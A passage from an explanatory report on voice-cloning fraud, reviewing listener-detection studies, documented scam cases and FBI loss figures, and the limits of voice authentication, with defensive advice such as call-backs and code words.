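Listeners in the Barrington and Lavan experiments judged the voices of strangers. Someone who hears a clone of their mother's voice has heard the real one for years. They might notice small errors that a stranger would miss, or they might recognise the voice and stop listening critically. There is little evidence on this, and the results conflict.

The clearest sign that knowing a voice helps comes from a survey of 200 people by Wenger and colleagues in *Hello, It's Me* (2021). Participants distinguished synthetic speech from the real speaker with about 50% accuracy when the voice was unfamiliar and nearly 80% when it was familiar. The synthesisers are now old and may have copied individual voices less faithfully than current ones do, which would have given people who knew those voices more errors to notice.

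Another experiment from the same year is easy to misread. Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, cloned a professor at their university from about three hours of recordings and tested 102 people on ten real clips and eleven fakes. On average, the participants detected 37% of the fakes. Gohsen and colleagues' review describes the professor as familiar to the participants, but about a third of them did not know his voice. The results differed widely between groups:

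| Group | Participants | Fakes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Students who knew him from online lectures | 19 | 55% |
| Students who knew him in person | 14 | 63% |
| Colleagues | 17 | 27% |
| Mixed group, about two-thirds strangers | 52 | 27% |

The students' results suggest that familiarity helps, but the speaker's colleagues also knew him and did no better than the group made up mostly of strangers. The students were younger and worked with computers, and Barnekow and colleagues suspect that they were more motivated and may have ignored the request to listen only once. Any of these differences could explain why the students did better.

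The researchers also left "no idea" answers out of the percentages and gave "rather real" and "rather fake" half the weight of a firm answer, so these aren't ordinary accuracy scores, and 50% may not be the right chance level. They had added effects such as noise and reverb to make studio recordings of the professor sound less polished. Some participants said they had based their decisions on noise and reverb, so the added effects may have made the real professor sound fake.

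Tests with famous voices have not settled whether knowing a voice helps listeners detect a clone. López-Jareño and colleagues asked listeners whether they knew each Spanish celebrity's voice. Accuracy was 76.7% for familiar voices and 73.9% for unfamiliar ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 28 listeners and 20 relevant clips, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Gohsen's participants heard about 15 seconds of each real newsreader before the test, and some said they judged clips by whether they matched the voice they remembered. But everyone heard these samples, so the experiment can't show whether they helped.

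In August 2026, the University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026) announced a study that may soon provide more evidence. Members of the public will compare Caine's licensed ElevenLabs replica with genuine recordings of his voice. The announcement contains no results. Even clear results would concern a voice that people know from films, which is different from the voice of someone they have spoken to for years.

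None of these experiments asked people to detect a current clone of a friend or relative. The closest is *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan, 2025), which cloned the voices of people who took part in pairs with someone they knew. Forty-seven of them rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's for qualities such as trustworthiness and competence, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The strangers tended to prefer the clones, while people who knew the speaker rated the clones the same as the recordings or lower.

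Friends therefore seem to respond to flaws that strangers don't notice or don't mind. The listeners weren't asked whether the voices were real, so the study can't show whether this reaction would turn into suspicion during a call. A better copy might not provoke it at all, because these listeners found a clone more trustworthy the more they thought it sounded like the original speaker.

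## Scam calls and voice authentication

Scam callers don't warn the listener that the voice may be fake, and they usually give the listener something more urgent to think about. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro, of California, received in May. A man said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. Del Mastro then heard what she took to be her daughter having a panic attack, apologising and saying how scared she was, before the voice cut off.

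The man ordered her to leave the house and not to speak. Over the next five hours she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. She discovered the fraud when she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

The evidence for a clone is that Del Mastro recognised the voice, which is weaker evidence than it seems because an actor or an unrelated recording of a crying woman might also convince a terrified parent. Police were still investigating in October. Whatever the voice was, advice about listening for odd pauses would have been little use to her, because none of the listening experiments used crying or panicked speech and she had no chance to ask the voice a question.

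### Frauds against companies

Companies have lost far more. Sun and colleagues cite a 2019 case in which a UK energy company transferred $243,000 after a voice clone impersonated the chief executive of its parent company. In 2024, a Hong Kong finance worker at the engineering firm Arup paid HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million, after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Arshad reports that the worker had suspected phishing but dropped his suspicions when he seemed to recognise the other colleagues on the call, who were all fake too. The case can't show how much the voices contributed, because he also had faces and a group of apparent colleagues to reassure him.

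In the largest recent case, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment in November 2026 alleging that three men and their associates took more than $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (2026), the group would ask an employee for help with a confidential transaction and use AI to mimic the chief executive's voice or image on calls. The fake executive would then refer the employee to people posing as lawyers at an international firm, and the employee would wire money to an account the group controlled. Prosecutors itemised six losses, ranging from $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company.

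These are allegations, and the three men were awaiting extradition when prosecutors announced the charges. There is also little public evidence about the cloning. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that the prosecutors' press release does not identify the tools or explain how the imitation worked. Prosecutors say that one defendant mainly played British lawyers and used a handwritten script, which included lines meant to stop employees from discussing the calls with colleagues. The employees probably didn't know how these lawyers sounded, so any confident voice might have worked.

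In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment firm received a written message that appeared to come from the chief executive. The employee followed its instruction to contact a lawyer, who was fake, and authorised a transfer of $2.85 million. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the firm's operations department caught the fraud in a check on the payment and stopped the transfer at the last moment.

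### What the official figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the latest totals from its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The bureau attaches an "AI related" label to some complaints, in addition to the type of crime. PPC Land's *ai linked fraud costs americans 893 million fbi reports for 2025* describes these as complaints that refer to AI, which may mean a chatbot-written email or a fake dating profile instead of a voice. The figures specifically for cloned voices are much smaller:

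| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| All 1,008,597 complaints | $20.9 billion |
| The 22,364 labelled as AI-related | $893 million |
| Business email compromise using AI-written emails or cloned voices | more than $30 million |
| "Distress scams" using a relative's cloned voice | more than $5 million |

The last two figures come from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. Distress scams, the category that fits Del Mastro's call, made up about 0.6% of the AI-related losses.

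Actual losses are probably a good deal higher than the reported figures. The six itemised losses in the New York indictment add up to $31.9 million, about as much as the FBI attributes to all AI-linked business email compromise in 2025. The indictment covers a longer period and includes a British victim, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Still, if one alleged network took $129 million, many victims of such fraud either didn't report it to the complaint centre or didn't mention AI.

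Surveys can include scam victims who never complain to the authorities. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimating that scammers took about $68 billion from 15 million American adults in 2025. About 12% of the scams in the survey involved AI or a deepfake, compared with 2% of complaints to the FBI. The 12% could be too low if victims didn't realise that a voice was synthetic, or too high if they wrongly blamed AI for a good impersonation.

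Older adults accounted for $352 million of the AI-related losses recorded by the FBI, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people, but Gallup found no difference between age groups in how often people fell for scams. Both could be true if older victims have more savings to lose.

AARP also cites figures from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that put losses to investment scams at $7.9 billion in 2025. That category covers false investment offers, whether or not the scammer used a cloned voice.

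### Why scam cases give no detection rate

The best-documented of these cases show that people will send large sums on the word of a synthetic voice, but not how often people detect one. Someone who hangs up on a clone has lost nothing and has little reason to report it, so a scam that fails 99 times in 100 can still produce a steady supply of victims. The New York indictment hints at how much data is missing. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group targeted thousands of companies. Most presumably didn't pay, but some may have ignored the first email and never heard a voice.

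A victim's decision to pay is also poor evidence that the voice sounded real to them. Scammers create urgency, claim authority and can fake the caller ID. *Can You Tell It's AI?* cites research by Tu and colleagues in which people often complied with scam calls despite expressing suspicion. A listener can therefore notice something odd about a voice and still pay, much as the Arup worker overrode his doubts.

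Scammers don't need much skill to make a clone. In March 2025, Consumer Reports found that four of six popular cloning products let its researchers easily copy a voice from publicly available audio. Users only had to tick a box saying they had the right to clone the voice.

### Scam scripts in the laboratory

*Can You Tell It's AI?* is one of the few studies to test listeners with scam scripts. The researchers wrote four openings for scam calls, about bank fraud, unpaid tax, a lottery and a prize. Two commercial AI voices and two American men each performed two of the scripts, once calmly and once urgently, which gave 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The scripts included the same "ums" and repetitions for the AI voices and the men.

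The 22 listeners labelled 37.5% of the clips correctly, which the paper describes as reliably worse than guessing. But it also reports a d′ of about zero, which would mean that they were guessing. The two results probably conflict because listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers scored as wrong, so 50% was not the right chance level.

The published results for each clip imply that between 12% and 21% of all answers were "unsure". Excluding those answers raises accuracy to between 42% and 47%. Based on the same results, d′ for all listeners' answers combined is at most about 0.1. These listeners got almost no useful information from the sound, but there is little reason to think that they systematically mistook cloned voices for real ones and real voices for cloned ones.

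Urgent delivery may have made the AI voices more convincing. "Human" was the most common answer for all four urgent AI clips, but for only two of the four calm ones. Many listeners took hesitations and emotion as signs of a real person, and the AI voices had both. Some also judged by the script, labelling a bank's call as AI because they assumed banks use automated systems. That may be a sensible way to guess whether a voice is AI, but it doesn't help listeners tell whether the call is a scam.

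Nine of the listeners had attended cybersecurity awareness programmes, and they averaged 6.4 correct answers out of 16, against 6.0 for the whole group.

The experiment used only two human speakers, so one flat reader could have shifted the results considerably. People may also sound less natural reading scripted "ums" aloud than they do in conversation. The AI voices were generic, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a scam in the voice of someone they know. Nobody asked the listeners whether they would have done what the caller wanted.

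### Checks that don't depend on the sound

A person who hangs up and calls a relative or colleague on a number they already have doesn't need to judge the voice, because the new call goes to the real person's phone. Del Mastro's daughter was at work throughout the five hours, so an early call to her might have prevented the whole loss. Calling back also does little harm when the original call was genuine, whereas rejecting every voice that sounds slightly wrong would turn away real callers.

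The call-back number has to come from the listener's own records. In the New York case, the fake executive referred employees to fake lawyers, so anyone who used the contact details in the message would have reached another member of the group. A call-back can also fail if criminals have taken over the real person's phone number, known as SIM swapping, though the FBI received only 971 complaints about this in 2025.

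A secret family word works in a similar way, because cloning software can copy how a daughter speaks but can't supply a word she has never said in public. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher who studies voices and persuasion, recommends one to Arshad. Her research suggests that people become less guarded when a voice resembles one they know, so it makes sense to agree on the word in advance.

A code word may not help in a staged kidnapping. The man who called Del Mastro could have refused to put her daughter back on the line to give it, and a frightened parent might accept that. Calling the daughter, or having someone else call her, would still have exposed the scam.

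Companies can do the equivalent by requiring a second person to confirm large payments through a separate channel. The rule has to apply even when the chief executive demands secrecy, because secrecy was part of the alleged scheme.

### How voice authentication works

Some banks and government agencies use voice authentication, in which software compares a caller's voice with a stored sample. At enrolment, the customer repeats a phrase or speaks normally for a while, and a model converts the recording into a numerical summary of the voice, similar to the kind cloning systems use to copy a speaker. When someone later calls and claims to be that customer, the software summarises the new speech, calculates a similarity score, and accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold.

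Voice authentication software can accept an impostor (a false acceptance) or reject the real customer (a false rejection), perhaps because of a cold or a bad line. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

The security company McAfee says that three seconds of audio were enough to make a clone with an "85% match" to the original speaker. This doesn't mean that 85% of listeners would believe the clone. We also can't tell whether a bank's software would accept it without knowing the score the software requires.

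Tests with ordinary impostors can give false reassurance too. A bank might set its threshold so that only one stranger in 1,000 gets through, but those strangers sound like the customer by chance, while a clone is designed to. In 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox reported in Vice that a synthetic copy of his own voice had got him into his account at Lloyds Bank. One success by an account holder shows that such a system can fail, but not how often.

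A voice authentication system needs a separate check for synthetic speech, because a good clone may pass the check of the speaker's identity. This second check also causes more false rejections, since detectors wrongly flag some real speech. A bank could choose a more lenient setting, but it would then miss more clones.

### Agents who judge by ear

Unlike voice authentication software, a call-centre agent who decides that a caller "sounds right" may have no stored recording for comparison. The agent has usually never met the customer either.

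Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this task in *ASVspoof 2019*, which describes the dataset used in the first Fraunhofer game. They asked 1,145 people to imagine working in a bank's call centre and to judge whether voices were human and whether they matched a particular speaker. The quality of the fakes varied widely, but listeners could not tell the best of them from real speech. The fakes came from 2019 synthesisers, so agents would probably find current clones even harder to detect. A real agent would also be handling mostly genuine calls, with a customer waiting for an answer.

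### Voice as one factor among several

Since 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's digital identity guidelines for federal agencies have not accepted any biometric on its own. The user must also have a physical item, such as a registered phone or a security key. One reason the institute gives is that biometrics are not secrets. This applies strongly to voices, because people share them in videos, voicemail greetings and every phone call, and a customer can't replace their voice the way they can replace a stolen password.

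Voice is still reasonable as one factor among several. It stops impostors who haven't cloned the customer's voice, and it is easy for customers who struggle with passwords. The questions it often replaces, such as a date of birth or a mother's maiden name, are not very secure either. The FBI received 67,456 complaints about personal data breaches in 2025, and a criminal who buys stolen records may have all the answers. Someone with both the records and a clone would still need the customer's registered phone.

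The benefit of voice authentication depends on what a match allows the caller to do. If a high similarity score lets a caller change the registered phone number or skip the other checks, voice is in practice the only factor. It is safer to keep the other checks for every caller and add more when the match is poor.

Even a perfect voice check at the bank would not stop criminals from impersonating the bank to the customer. In 2025, the FBI received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, with losses of $359.7 million, and warned of criminals who pose as a financial institution's support staff. A generic AI voice or an ordinary human one is enough, because customers don't know what the bank's employees sound like. The customer's best protection is again to hang up and call the number on the back of their card.
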